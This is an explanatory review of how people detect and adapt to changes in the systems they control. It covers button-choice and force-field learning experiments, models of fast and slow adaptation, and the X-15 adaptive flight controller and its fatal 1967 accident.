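Another explanation is that people prefer the safe button. When both buttons were equally good throughout, participants who saw both results pressed the risky one 44 per cent of the time. In the groups where the risky button changed, participants pressed it 52 per cent of the time after trial 50 if it had been improving and 36 per cent if it had been getting worse, a difference of 8 points in each direction. Among participants who saw only one result, the differences were 6 points up and 5 points down. The comparison is rough, because the preference for the safe button grew during the task and the 44 per cent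 is an average over all 100 trials. But much of the apparent slowness to notice good news may be reluctance to take a risk. An experiment in which a safe button improves while a risky one stays the same would help to separate the two explanations.

Low stakes may also have contributed. After trial 50, the improving button gave an average of 127.5 more points per trial than the safe one, so participants who never switched missed out on about 6,400 points. Cheyette and colleagues paid participants one cent per thousand points, so the mistake cost about 6 cents.

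### Why it helps to favour recent experience

People who gave more weight to recent results adapted better in both directions. Konstantinidis and colleagues found this by fitting three models of learning to each participant's choices and dividing participants into better and worse adapters according to their last 30 choices. In one model, the delta rule, a higher learning rate gives recent results more weight, and the better adapters had higher learning rates. The other two models gave equivalent results, as did data from another study in which both options were risky.

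Under the delta rule, a lower learning rate makes a person's estimate lag further behind a button's improving chances. Suppose someone starts with a correct estimate of the improving button's chances and sees its every result. With luck averaged out, a learning rate of 0.30 brings the estimate to 50 per cent at about trial 53, three trials late. A rate of 0.06 takes until about trial 67, and a rate of 0.02 until about trial 92. The median rate among people who saw both results of the improving button was 0.06.

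In another of the models, instance-based learning, choices depend on memories of past results. A result from k trials ago adds k⁻ᵈ to the strength of a memory, where d sets the speed of forgetting. Among people who saw one result, the median d was 1.39 when the risky button was getting worse, so a result from five trials ago counted 11 per cent as much as the latest. It counted 38 per cent as much when the button was improving and 66 per cent as much when nothing changed.

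Good memory can be a disadvantage when the rules change. Lejarraga and colleagues, as described by Cheyette and colleagues, found that groups made better choices than individuals while conditions were stable but had more trouble adapting after a sudden change. The researchers attributed this to the groups' better memory, which let old results keep influencing their choices.

Forgetting doesn't account for all the persistence, however. Cheyette and colleagues simulated people who forget very quickly, using a d of 5 from earlier research, and these simulated participants still switched buttons sooner than real ones did. They chose the improving button half the time by trial 77, compared with trial 98 for real participants, and left the worsening button at trial 34 instead of 50.

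Konstantinidis and colleagues describe reliance on recent experience as an individual trait, but their results make this doubtful. They assigned people to conditions at random, so the groups should have had similar traits at the start, yet the fitted learning rates differed clearly between conditions. What people experienced during the task must have affected how much they relied on recent results. No participant completed both conditions; the researchers only simulated how people with high and low reliance would behave in the opposite one. The learning rates were also estimated from the same choices that show who adapted, so the link between the two is partly a product of the method. A stronger test would measure someone's learning rate in one task and use it to predict how they adapt in another.

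### When persistence is the better choice

Someone who changes strategy after every failure will often abandon a good one. Suppose a strategy succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but only 20 per cent of the time after the rules change. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a change before each trial, a single failure raises the probability that one has happened to 4 per cent. Two failures in a row raise it to 17 per cent, three to 46 and four to 78. Persisting through three failures is therefore reasonable. But if the chance of a change is 20 per cent per trial, a single failure raises the probability to 50 per cent.

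Slow adaptation may be a sensible response to earlier experience. A participant who has fought the same simulated fire sixteen times before the experimenter changes the conditions has good reason to believe that changes are rare. People may also think a system is steadier than it is when they are acting on it. In Weiss and colleagues' card task, a changing environment seemed more stable to participants when they interacted with it than when they only observed it.

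Even a person who is certain that the rules have changed may do better to keep the old strategy. Suppose the old strategy now earns 6 points per trial and an alternative would earn 8, but the person would lose 12 points to early mistakes while learning it. Switching is worthwhile only if the new conditions last more than six trials. If the old conditions have a one-in-four chance of returning on each trial, the new ones will last four trials on average, and the person should keep the old strategy. If the chance is one in twenty, the new conditions will last 20 trials on average, and switching gains 40 points for the 12 lost in learning.

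Checking an abandoned option can also lose points. In the button task, pressing the improving risky button on every tenth trial up to trial 50 loses 500 points on average, which is little compared with the 6,400 points at stake. But if the button never improves and keeps giving a reward only 1 per cent of the time, checking it every tenth trial loses about 2,450 points over the whole task. Someone who thinks the chance of such an improvement is below about 30 per cent would do better never to check than to check that often. Checking less often would lose fewer points but would take longer to reveal a real improvement.

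## How do people relearn a changed system, and does practice with change help?

People can learn a changed system without erasing what they knew about the old one. They therefore relearn the old system faster if it returns, but its opposite may be harder to learn. Practice with change also helps, mostly in tasks that resemble the practised one. The most detailed evidence on relearning comes from experiments on arm movements, where researchers can measure what a person expects from the system on a single attempt.

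### Learning to push against a force

In a force-field experiment, a participant holds the handle of a robot and reaches for a target about 10 cm away. At first the handle moves freely. Then the robot begins to push the hand sideways, with a force that grows with the hand's speed. The same muscle effort now produces a different movement, so the dynamics have changed. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi described this kind of experiment in 1994.

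The force initially bends the hand's path into a hook, but with practice the path becomes almost straight again, as recordings in *The influence of catch trials on the consolidation of motor memory* show. Participants could achieve this by stiffening the arm, which resists a push from any direction, or by learning to push against this particular force. Researchers can tell which by removing the force without warning. A stiff arm would still move straight, while someone who has learned to push back would veer to the other side, an error called an after-effect. *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?* (2022) measured this after-effect in 22 people, removing the force on only a few movements so that they had little chance to unlearn their response.

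An after-effect could also appear if people had learned to aim to one side, and the 2022 study favours an explanation of this kind. White and Diedrichsen (2013) report evidence against it in *Flexible Switching of Feedback Control Mechanisms Allows for Learning*. On some movements, their robot kept the hand on a straight line between two stiff virtual walls, called a channel. Someone aiming to one side would press hardest against the wall near the end of the movement, but the participants who had learned pressed hardest in the middle, when the hand was moving fastest and the force field would have been strongest.

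### How an old response returns

Savings means that people learn something faster the second time, even after they seem to have unlearned it. Interference means that learning one system slows learning another, usually its opposite. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, explained both effects with two processes that learn from the same errors. The slow process learns little from each error but retains it well, while the fast process learns a lot and soon forgets it.

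Let 1 be the push that would exactly cancel the first force field, and −1 the push that would cancel the opposite field. With the values that best fitted the participants, the model is

error = push needed − actual push

slow(next) = 0.992 × slow + 0.02 × error

fast(next) = 0.59 × fast + 0.21 × error

actual push = slow + fast

In the second and third lines, the first number sets how much the process retains from one movement to the next, and the second is its learning rate. Without further errors, the slow process loses half its size in about 86 movements, while the fast process loses 93 per cent in five.

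Suppose someone makes 100 movements in the first field and then 3 in the opposite one. A channel then holds the error at zero, so the person has no new error to learn from.

| Stage | Slow part | Fast part | Actual push |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 movements in the first field | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| After 3 movements in the opposite field | 0.46 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| After 3 movements in the channel | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
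| After 8 movements in the channel | 0.43 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| After 90 movements in the channel | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

After the brief reversal, most of the slow part remains, but the fast part cancels it out, so the push is almost zero. Measuring only the push would therefore miss what the person still remembers of the first field. In the channel, the fast part fades first and the old push returns, an effect called spontaneous recovery. The push then declines as the slow part fades too. A longer reversal removes more of the old learning. If it lasts 20 movements instead of 3, the slow part falls to 0.13 and the push recovers to only 0.12.

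Smith and colleagues tested this prediction on 14 people. After a short period in the opposite field, participants pushed against the channel with almost no force, or slightly in the opposite direction. The original push then returned over the next 10 to 20 movements and gradually faded. Half the participants had started with a clockwise field and half with a counterclockwise one. In both groups the push returned in the direction they had learned first, so a general tendency to drift to one side can't explain the result.

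The same numbers produce savings and interference. The next table compares three people who start with almost no push. One has never experienced a force field, and the other two have just made the 103 movements in the example.

| What the person does next | Push in the required direction after 3 movements |
|---|---|
| Learns a field for the first time | 0.36 |
| Returns to the original field | 0.63 |
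| Continues in the opposite field | 0.09 |

The second person reaches 0.63 in three movements, compared with 56 the first time. The remaining slow part speeds up this person's learning but slows the third person's. If there were only one learning process, a push of zero would mean that nothing remained of the earlier learning, so all three people would learn at the same speed.

The recovery depends on one process forgetting faster than the other, not just on having two processes. Kojima and colleagues had earlier found savings in monkeys' eye movements and proposed one process for making the movements larger and another for making them smaller. That model also predicts savings, but in its basic form it predicts that the push will stay at zero in the channel.

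The two-rate model does not explain some findings. *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference* (2010) compared people who had spent different amounts of time in one field before learning the opposite one. The differences between the groups lasted longer than the model predicts, which suggests at least one process slower than the two in the model. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* (2022) points out that people also learn faster from a consistent disturbance than from an inconsistent one. To explain this, the model needs learning rates that change with experience.

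### Storing several models of the system

Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert proposed a different explanation in 2021. In their contextual-inference model, COIN, people store a separate memory for each situation, or context, and infer which one they are in. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* (2026) describes how, after each movement, the learner combines earlier beliefs with the new evidence to update the probability of every context and revise the associated memories. The learner may also conclude that the context is new and needs its own memory.

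A much simpler version shows how an old response could return without any forgetting. Suppose a person has stored the correct push for both fields, 1 and −1, and weights each by the probability p that it applies. The push is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Just after the reversal, the person is undecided, so p is 0.5 and the push is zero. In the channel, suppose the movements provide no evidence either way. The person believes that the field has a 10 per cent chance of changing before each movement, and that 80 per cent of changes lead to the first field, which they have met far more often. The probability then changes according to

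p(next) = 0.9p + 0.08

After ten movements, p is 0.70 and the push is 0.39. Both memories are the same as before, and only the person's belief about which one applies has changed.

Different models can reproduce spontaneous recovery, so it can't be used to determine which model is right. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* (2023) reproduced both spontaneous recovery and savings with a simplified version of COIN. *Prospective errors determine motor learning* (2015) reproduced spontaneous recovery with another model.

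A reminder of the original field distinguishes the two explanations better. Suppose the original field returns for two movements after 20 movements in the channel, when the push in the two-rate example is 0.39. The push jumps to 0.58, but most of the increase is in the fast part, so five movements later the push is back to 0.40. Under contextual inference, the reminder is strong evidence about which field applies, so the old push should return and stay until something contradicts it. *Structuring the World* (2026) lists this kind of return, called evoked recovery, among effects found in many areas of learning, and attributes it to separate memories for separate contexts. Either model could explain a brief jump, so researchers need to measure how long the recovered push lasts.

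The two-rate model also has trouble explaining how people learn two opposite fields during the same period. People can learn both if suitable cues indicate which one is coming, but the model has only one slow process, so each movement in one field should undo some of what they learned in the other. Researchers extended the model by giving each field its own slow process and keeping a single fast one, but this version does not predict spontaneous recovery when people learn both fields together. *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* (Forano and Franklin, 2020) reports evidence of recovery in two such experiments, which suggests that each field also has its own fast process.

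If so, the two explanations are partly compatible. People may store a separate memory for each context, and each memory may have parts that learn and fade at different speeds. Contextual inference still better explains how someone can switch quickly between two familiar systems, as the tracking participants did.

Part of the fast process may be a conscious strategy that people can drop when asked. In *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation* (2023), 16 people controlled a cursor that moved at an angle to their hand. The researchers then reversed the angle until the participants had apparently unlearned their first response. When told to stop compensating and move straight to the target, without seeing the cursor, the participants showed the first response again. They had been hiding it by deliberately aiming the other way.

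*Early-Stage Alzheimer's Disease Affects Fast But Not Slow Adaptive Processes* (2024) offers similar evidence. Patients with impaired memory for facts and events compensated for a force field slightly less than healthy people did, but still showed clear spontaneous recovery. In the fitted two-rate model, their fast process learned from errors at about the normal rate but forgot more between movements. This supports a link between the fast process and conscious memory, although the researchers could measure the two processes only by assuming the two-rate model.

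The 2026 study that describes COIN also argues that even unconscious adaptation has separate mechanisms for choosing a movement and for carrying it out. The two-rate model instead divides learning by speed.

### Learning two opposite systems at once

People often fail to learn two opposite force fields together even when they know which one is coming. White and Diedrichsen proposed that people can learn both only if the two situations already call for different control policies. In their task, people reach with both hands. In one version, each hand controls its own cursor, so if a robot pushes one hand off course, only that hand needs to correct. In the other, a single cursor appears midway between the hands, so either hand can help correct it.

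People switched between these policies immediately. When the task changed at random, the hand that the robot had not pushed made 2 per cent of the correction with two cursors and 12 per cent with one. Even with one cursor, the hands were far from sharing the correction equally, but the difference between the tasks was as large on the first movement after a switch as on later ones. Seeing a picture of the targets and cursors before the movement was enough to produce this difference.

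In the main experiment, eight people switched at random between the two tasks. One task always came with a leftward force on both hands and the other with a rightward force. Another eight people always controlled two cursors, and an extra target and cursor appeared in the middle of the screen only before one of the two forces. The experimenters told both groups that the display predicted the direction of the force.

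The first group learned. Their initial errors were 24 per cent smaller when the task predicted the force than when it did not, and they showed after-effects. The second group showed no measurable learning in nearly 200 movements, although they could see the cue and knew what it meant. Four people for whom the force always pushed the same way learned more than even the first group.

This limits what contextual inference can explain on its own. The cue identified the context before every movement, so the second group didn't need to infer it, but they still didn't develop two separate responses. Knowing which situation applies seems to help only if a person already has, or can build, a different way of controlling each one.

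The groups were small, however, and Osu and colleagues had earlier reported that people can use a colour cue to learn randomly changing fields. White and Diedrichsen also mention evidence that a colour cue works better if people have previously seen it together with different target locations. Cues that don't help at first may become useful with the right training.

### Practising one situation or several

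Varied practice could prepare people for a change by teaching them more than one way to control a system. In *Cognitive inflexibility and the development and use of strategies*, which followed their research group's 2003 work on changes in FireChief, Cañas, Antolí and colleagues compared training on one repeated scenario with varied training. They found that the type of training affected how flexibly people changed strategy.

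In the repeated scenario, participants fought the same fire 16 times, with two trucks, two helicopters and a strong easterly wind. They increasingly chose to build a barrier, the strategy that worked best there. According to De Obeso Orendain and Wood, the four best performers built one on 50 of their 64 trials, and the four worst on 27. Specialising was sensible as long as the wind stayed the same. But when both groups built barriers, the best four scored 87 points and the worst four 71, so strategy was only part of the difference between them.

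Specialising could cause trouble later if it leaves the alternatives with very low utilities, which is how the learner in the previous section got stuck. Suppose varied training leaves the usual strategy with a utility of 8 and an alternative with 6, because each has worked in some scenarios. If the usual strategy now earns only 2 and the learning rate is 0.2, the person switches after two bad results. Varied training would help by keeping the alternative in use, even if it taught the person nothing about detecting change.

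Too much variety may make it harder to learn any one situation well. Li and colleagues note that Massey and Wu changed the urns and the chance of a switch after every trial. This probably drew participants' attention to both, but may also have stopped them from learning how to adjust to either.

### Learning to expect frequent changes

People may also learn how often to expect a change. Wen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transfer of Learned Cognitive Flexibility to Novel Stimuli and Task Sets* with a card-sorting task. Participants had to work out from unreliable feedback which feature of the cards to match. The correct feature changed often for one group and rarely for the other, with about 80 adults in each. Both groups then moved to an environment where it changed at a medium rate.

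Participants who had experienced frequent changes adapted faster when they moved to a new environment. The benefit also appeared when the new environment used a different task or different stimuli, so they had learned more than a particular set of rules. But they may have just continued to behave as they had in the first environment, which had ended only a few minutes earlier.

Xu, Wen and colleagues tested this possibility in a later study, *Learning task rule updating strategies requires extensive practice* (2025), in which each participant experienced both rates of change. The cards lay on a picture of a wooden or a stone table. The rule changed every 10 trials at one table and every 30 at the other. Feedback was wrong 20 per cent of the time. In the test blocks, the rule changed every 20 trials at both tables, so any remaining difference in behaviour had to come from what participants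 had learned about the tables.

A participant who knows how often the rule changes at each table should respond differently to the same negative feedback. Suppose the probability of a rule change on each trial is 1 in 10 at one table and 1 in 30 at the other. If the participant was sure of the rule until now, one piece of negative feedback should raise their estimate of the probability that it has changed to 31 per cent at the first table but only 12 per cent at the second.

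After one day of training, the 55 participants in the first experiment changed rules more often at the fast-changing table during ordinary blocks, but not during test blocks. They seemed to be responding to recent changes rather than to the table. In the second experiment, another 55 people trained over four days, and their learning rate for negative feedback was higher at the fast-changing table even in the test blocks.

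This is modest evidence that people had learned about the tables. Their learning rate for positive feedback and how often they changed rules did not differ in the test blocks. The four-day experiment also differed from the first in the order of training as well as the amount. Training began with longer runs at one table and only gradually moved to frequent alternation. Xu and colleagues chose this order because earlier research had found that it helps people learn separate contexts, and it may have contributed to the result as much as the extra days did.

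### Which benefits carry over to other tasks

Practice in switching rules seems to carry over to similar tasks more easily than to different ones. In *Cognitive flexibility training has direct and near transfer effects*, preschool children received feedback while learning to switch rules in a card-sorting game. A week later, they still did better at the game, even with new rules and pictures. They did not improve on three other tests of mental control. The researchers suggest that the feedback mainly taught them to switch rules, which the other tests did not require.

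Siqi-Liu, Longman and Egner, in *Domain-specific cognitive flexibility*, found a similar limit even between two kinds of switching. In three experiments that varied how often people had to change tasks, frequent changes made people better prepared for them but did not make it easier to shift attention. In two other experiments, frequent shifts of attention made those shifts easier but did not make it easier to change tasks.

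Wen and colleagues' participants did transfer what they had learned to a new task, but it was another card-sorting task with the same kind of decision. These results make it unlikely that practice with change makes people more flexible in general. It is unclear how much such practice would help an operator, because none of these tasks involved controlling a moving system. A pilot who has practised with one kind of control failure might be better prepared for a different failure of the same controls, but the card-sorting results are only indirect evidence for this.

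### Helping people and warning them

Training takes time, so helping people when the change happens may be more practical. *Adaptation to change in binary choice* (Ferreira and Gonzalez, 2024) tested an intervention in a task where one of two options gradually became better or worse. The intervention helped mainly when the option was improving, the change participants found harder to adapt to. A computer model of memory-based learning adapted better than the participants, and Ferreira and Gonzalez suggest that such models could guide future interventions.

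The simplest way to help people is to announce the change. In the previous section's example of a strategy whose success rate falls from 80 to 20 per cent, a person who expected changes to be rare needed four failures in a row to be nearly 80 per cent sure that a change had happened. If a credible warning first raises the person's estimate of the chance of a change to 50 per cent, one failure is enough.

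A warning of this kind speeds up detection but does not tell people how to control the new system. White and Diedrichsen's experiment comes closest to testing whether announcing the new dynamics helps people control it. Knowing before each movement which way the force would push did not help participants in the cue-only group, but they had to learn two unfamiliar systems at once, with the force changing direction at random. A driver who sees a sign for ice on a road they have driven every winter already knows how to steer on ice and only needs to know when to do it. An announcement is likely to help that driver much more, although measuring how much would require an experiment that warned only some of the participants.

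Warnings can also mislead. Suppose an operator believes that a warning is right half the time, but in fact only one in ten is followed by a change. After a warning and one failure, the operator will be 80 per cent sure that the rules have changed, when the true probability is 31 per cent. An operator who then changes strategy will usually be abandoning one that still works.

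## What happens when pilots fly aircraft whose controllers adjust themselves?

Adaptive flight controllers can spare pilots much of this relearning. They measure how the aircraft responds and change their own parameters to keep that response the same, so the pilot can fly as before. But a pilot who feels no difference may not find out that the aircraft has changed.

NASA and the US Air Force tested a self-adjusting controller on the X-15 rocket plane. A typical flight took the X-15 above most of the atmosphere and back to a landing in about 12 minutes. The same movement of its tail surfaces had a strong effect in dense air and almost none at the top of the flight.

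### A simple adaptation law

Suppose the pilot moves the stick to request a roll rate of r degrees per second. The designers choose a reference response, which here is a roll rate of exactly r. The controller moves a control surface by k·r degrees, and the aircraft responds according to

roll rate = b·k·r

Here k is the controller's gain and b is the effectiveness of the surface, which nobody measures in flight. The error e is the reference roll rate minus the actual one. A simple adaptation law changes the gain after each measurement:

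k(next) = k + γ·e·r

The adaptation rate γ sets how far the gain moves in response to an error.

When b is 2 and k is 0.5, a request for 10 degrees per second moves the surface 5 degrees and produces the requested roll rate. If damage or thinner air then halves b to 1, the aircraft rolls at only 5 degrees per second. With γ at 0.005, successive updates raise the roll rate to 7.5, then 8.75, and on towards 10 as k approaches 1.

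Adaptation can be too fast. With the adaptation rate γ at 0.03, the roll rate goes from 5 to 20 and then to −10, so the aircraft rolls the wrong way. The pilot also affects the speed of adaptation, because the pilot's request, r, appears in both the error and the correction. Doubling the request has the same effect as quadrupling γ, and with no request the gain does not change.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky use a fuller law that also multiplies an adaptation rate by an error and a measured signal. The designers must know the sign of b, because if a control surface worked opposite to the way they assumed, each update would increase the error. The law also pulls the adjustable parameters back if they exceed a preset limit.

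### How the X-15's controller worked

One of the three X-15s carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller that worked differently. The pilot's stick set a desired rate of rotation. The controller compared this with the measured rate, multiplied the difference by a gain K and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. In a simplified version that ignores delays, the result is

actual rate = desired rate × bK / (1 + bK)

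If bK is 9, the aircraft reaches 90 per cent of the desired rate, and halving b reduces this only to 82 per cent. If bK is 1, halving b reduces the aircraft's rate from 50 to 33 per cent of the desired rate. A high gain therefore keeps the response nearly constant when b changes.

Too high a gain makes the system oscillate because the control surfaces take time to move. The MH-96's gain changer raised the gain until the system was about to oscillate, a level called the critical gain. A filter picked out signals near the frequency at which oscillation would start. The gain changer lowered the gain when these signals grew beyond a fixed level and raised it when they stayed small. In thin air the control surfaces had less effect, so the gain could go higher.

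According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 controller flew 65 times and gave an almost constant response wherever there was enough air for the control surfaces to work. Its designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. In a simulator, engineers changed the aircraft's stability so much that nobody could fly it without help, but pilots still rated its handling with the MH-96 as acceptable.

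In most phases of flight, however, pilots rated the adaptive X-15 about the same as the two X-15s with fixed gains. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain that pilots decide what response they want and move the stick until they get it, usually without noticing how far they have moved it. For much of the flight, pilots could therefore already compensate for the changes that the controller was correcting. This fits the tracking experiments in which people adapted to a changed gain without being aware of it.

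The MH-96, a self-adjusting controller, helped most at high altitude and on re-entry, when the aircraft oscillated at a frequency that changed quickly as the air grew denser. Pilots had trouble timing their corrections and could easily make the oscillation worse. The MH-96 usually stopped the oscillation before the air became dense. One pilot wrote that the system left him free to check his instruments and even do some sightseeing.

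### Losing control authority without noticing

A controller can compensate for a loss of effectiveness only while the surfaces can still move further. This remaining movement is its control authority. Suppose the surface in the first example can move at most 20 degrees, and the controller has had time to adapt to each new value of b.

| Effectiveness b | Surface movement for a roll of 10°/s | Fastest possible roll |
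|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5° | 40°/s |
| 1 | 10° | 20°/s |
| 0.5 | 20° | 10°/s |
| 0.4 | 20° (the limit) | 8°/s |

A pilot who never commands a roll rate above 10 degrees per second feels no difference between the first three rows, even though the aircraft has lost three-quarters of its ability to roll by the third row. With a fixed gain, the first halving of b would halve the response to the stick. The adaptive controller removes the prediction error that a pilot would use to detect the change.

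The X-15's MH-96 controller removed some cues that pilots were used to. Normally an aircraft's nose drops as it slows down, and lowering the landing gear changes its balance, but the MH-96 corrected both effects automatically. Thompson and Welsh report that the aircraft felt solid until the pilot lost control, so pilots had to watch their speed or rely on other signs, such as buffeting. They attribute the missing cues to the stick commanding a rate of rotation, a feature that controllers with a fixed gain can also have.

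Adaptation helped hide component failures. The MH-96 had duplicate electronic channels, and if one failed, the gain changer in the other could make up for most of the loss. In the 65 flights, NASA counted eight electronic failures that did not affect performance and that only maintenance technicians detected. This was good for safety in the short term, but it left pilots flying with less redundancy than they thought they had.

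Thompson and Welsh report that pilots tended to distrust the system at first and sometimes felt that it was flying the aircraft instead of them. As they used it more, they came to appreciate its benefits, but some later had a bad experience and learned to distrust it again.

### When the pilot's corrections change the controller

If the aircraft responds too weakly, the pilot may push the stick further while the controller raises its gain, making the combined correction too large. The X-15 had a specific version of this problem because the pilot's stick movements affected the gain changer.

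Fast stick movements produced signals in the range the filter picked out, so the gain changer lowered the gain as if the system had begun to oscillate. Turbulence, vibration and electrical noise had the same effect. The aircraft then responded more weakly, which could lead the pilot to move the stick even more. Even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling in the atmosphere, so this was usually only a nuisance.

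Large, sustained commands could have the opposite and more dangerous effect. Suppose an amplifier cannot produce a signal above 10. Its output varies when its input varies between 3 and 5, but stays at 10 when its input varies between 19 and 21. In the MH-96, a large command could similarly keep the gain changer from detecting an oscillation. The gain changer then raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

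NASA had seen the consequences before the fatal accident, when the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights. NASA published the record of one of them, in which the pilot made a fairly modest pitch command together with a roll command while the pitch gain was far too high. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces to control pitch and roll. The pitch control drove them to their maximum speed, so they could not also control roll.

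### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams took off on the adaptive X-15's 65th flight with a full programme of experiments. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr use the accident records to reconstruct the sequence of events.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | Electrical arcing in a wing-tip experiment disturbs the aircraft's systems |
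| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports warning lights for the flight-data computer and instruments |
| 1 min 33 s | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre; the aircraft banks too far and starts to drift to the right |
| 2 min 21 s | He reports that the pitch and roll dampers have switched off |
| 2 min 58 s | He switches to manual control of the thrusters |
| 3 min 32 s | He says that the aircraft seems "squirrelly" |
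| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate at their maximum speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft starts to break up |

The electrical noise first affected the gain changer, repeatedly driving the gains down and slowing their recovery. This would have mattered little in dense air, but near the top of the flight the X-15 depended on small thrusters to control its attitude. To save fuel, the MH-96 switched the thrusters on when the average gain reached 90 per cent of its maximum and off when it fell to 60 per cent. Because the gains were so often low, the automatic thrusters were off for most of the time above the atmosphere.

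Engineers had tried to prevent this. During development, sharp stick movements had lowered the gain enough to switch the thrusters off, so the engineers filtered out slow, large signals and changed the switching logic to keep the thrusters on during brief drops in gain. These changes protected the system against the pilot's inputs, but electrical noise also contains higher frequencies, which still reached the gain changer.

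Nothing in the cockpit showed Adams that the thrusters were off. According to Thompson and Welsh, the tail surfaces still worked when the thrusters first switched off, so he would have felt no difference. Later, each time he was due to perform a manoeuvre, the thrusters happened to have just come back on for a brief period, so the aircraft responded.

The flight peaked at 266,000 feet, according to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*. Soon afterwards, Adams was steering with the manual thrusters and appears to have misread his main attitude display. He had selected the less used of its two modes, which was meant for precise tracking, but Barshi and colleagues find that his control movements would have suited the normal mode. He turned the aircraft further from its direction of travel, and by 240,000 feet it was flying sideways and entered a spin. The automatic thrusters would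 have resisted the turn if they had been on.

### The final oscillation

During the spin, Adams's large commands and the aircraft's rapid rotation masked the signals that would normally have lowered the gains, and all the gains rose to their maximum. About ten seconds into the spin, a circuit designed to detect a broken sensor disconnected the yaw sensor because the aircraft was turning faster than 20 degrees per second. Adams received no indication of this either.

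The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into denser air. Its control surfaces quickly became more effective, so the pitch gain should have fallen, but it stayed high and the pitch control loop became unstable. Thompson and Welsh say that commands from either the pilot or the system kept the gain changer from lowering the gain.

The tail surfaces now swung through 20 degrees at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, so each sweep took about 0.8 seconds. Because they could move no faster, they could not respond to further commands. Adams had lost effective control of both pitch and roll, and the aircraft's movements grew until the forces broke it apart at around 60,000 feet.

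The pilot could have reduced the gain by hand, but he had no indication of a controller fault, and violent accelerations were throwing him about. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) describes him as incapacitated by them. Barshi and colleagues conclude that he had probably forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to the manual thrusters, as the procedure required. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation.

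### Causes that had nothing to do with adaptation

The accident began with an experiment that nobody had tested for high-altitude flight, because management did not require such tests for equipment it considered non-critical. The two-mode display and the lack of a reliable backup for flight data at high altitude were separate design problems.

The ground controllers also had evidence of trouble. Their data became erratic one minute after launch, Adams reported the warning lights, and one controller noticed unusually large movements of the control system. But they told Adams several times that the flight looked good. About a minute before he reported the spin, they told him his heading was going in the right direction. Barshi and colleagues think the ground controllers could very likely have saved the flight by ending the mission when the malfunctions first appeared.

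The accident board suspected that Adams was prone to vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board recommended a heading display for the control room and medical screening for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, so disorientation does not explain how the drift began.

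The adaptive controller contributed to the accident by disabling the thrusters without alerting the pilot and by keeping the gain too high after he had recovered from the spin. The second failure destroyed the aircraft. Thompson and Welsh stress the other causes but do not excuse the adaptive design, which was supposed to cope with practical limitations such as slow actuators and shared control surfaces. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

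### Would a modern adaptive controller have saved the aircraft?

Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path and began to spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with their own controller, the aircraft completed the flight almost as if nothing had failed.

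Part of the improvement comes from how Dydek and colleagues' controller handles the limits of the surfaces. In the earlier example, suppose b has fallen to 0.5 and k has risen to 2, so the fastest possible roll is 10 degrees per second. The pilot asks for 20. The surface is at its limit, but the simple law responds to the remaining error of 10 by raising k to 3 and then to 4. When the pilot next asks for a gentle 4 degrees per second, the aircraft rolls at 8. Dydek and colleagues' controller calculates how much of the error is due to the limit and adapts only to the rest. Here the limit accounts for all of the error, so k stays at 2 and the aircraft rolls at the requested 4 degrees per second.

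This solves a real problem, but the simulation is weak evidence about the accident. Dydek and colleagues write that no recorded flight data were available, although Thompson and Welsh had published recordings of the gain, the attitude and the movement of the control surfaces. Those recordings point to noise in the gain changer and missing thrusters, not to a tail surface that had lost most of its effect. The simulated aircraft had no thrusters. It also never recovered from the spin, so the simulation could not show what would have happened in the dive that followed.

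In the test, an automatic routine that corrected altitude and speed replaced the pilot. It could not misread a display, and it did not learn or change its strategy. The test therefore left out the interaction between pilot and controller that made the real flight difficult.

The successful simulation also shows how a better controller could make it harder for a pilot to notice a loss of control authority. After the failure, the right-hand surface had the equivalent of only 6 degrees of movement in each direction instead of 30, and the controller worked at or near its limits for long periods, yet the flight path looked almost normal. A pilot on board could have thought the aircraft was working normally when it had very little control left to handle a gust or a sudden turn.

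### Limiting adaptation and informing the pilot

The MH-96 already included some limits on adaptation. Fixed-gain channels ran alongside the adaptive ones and kept the total gain from falling too low, so the aircraft stayed flyable in the atmosphere when noise reduced the adaptive gains. The engineers also lowered the system's maximum gain to avoid shaking the tail structure. But no fixed maximum suits the whole flight, because a gain that is safe and useful in thin air can be far too high a minute later in dense air.

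Thompson and Welsh suggest changes to the aircraft that would have prevented the final oscillation, such as faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll. They also suggest replacing the mechanical link between stick and surfaces with an electrical one. The mechanical link let pilots saturate the adaptive system by commanding more than it could handle.

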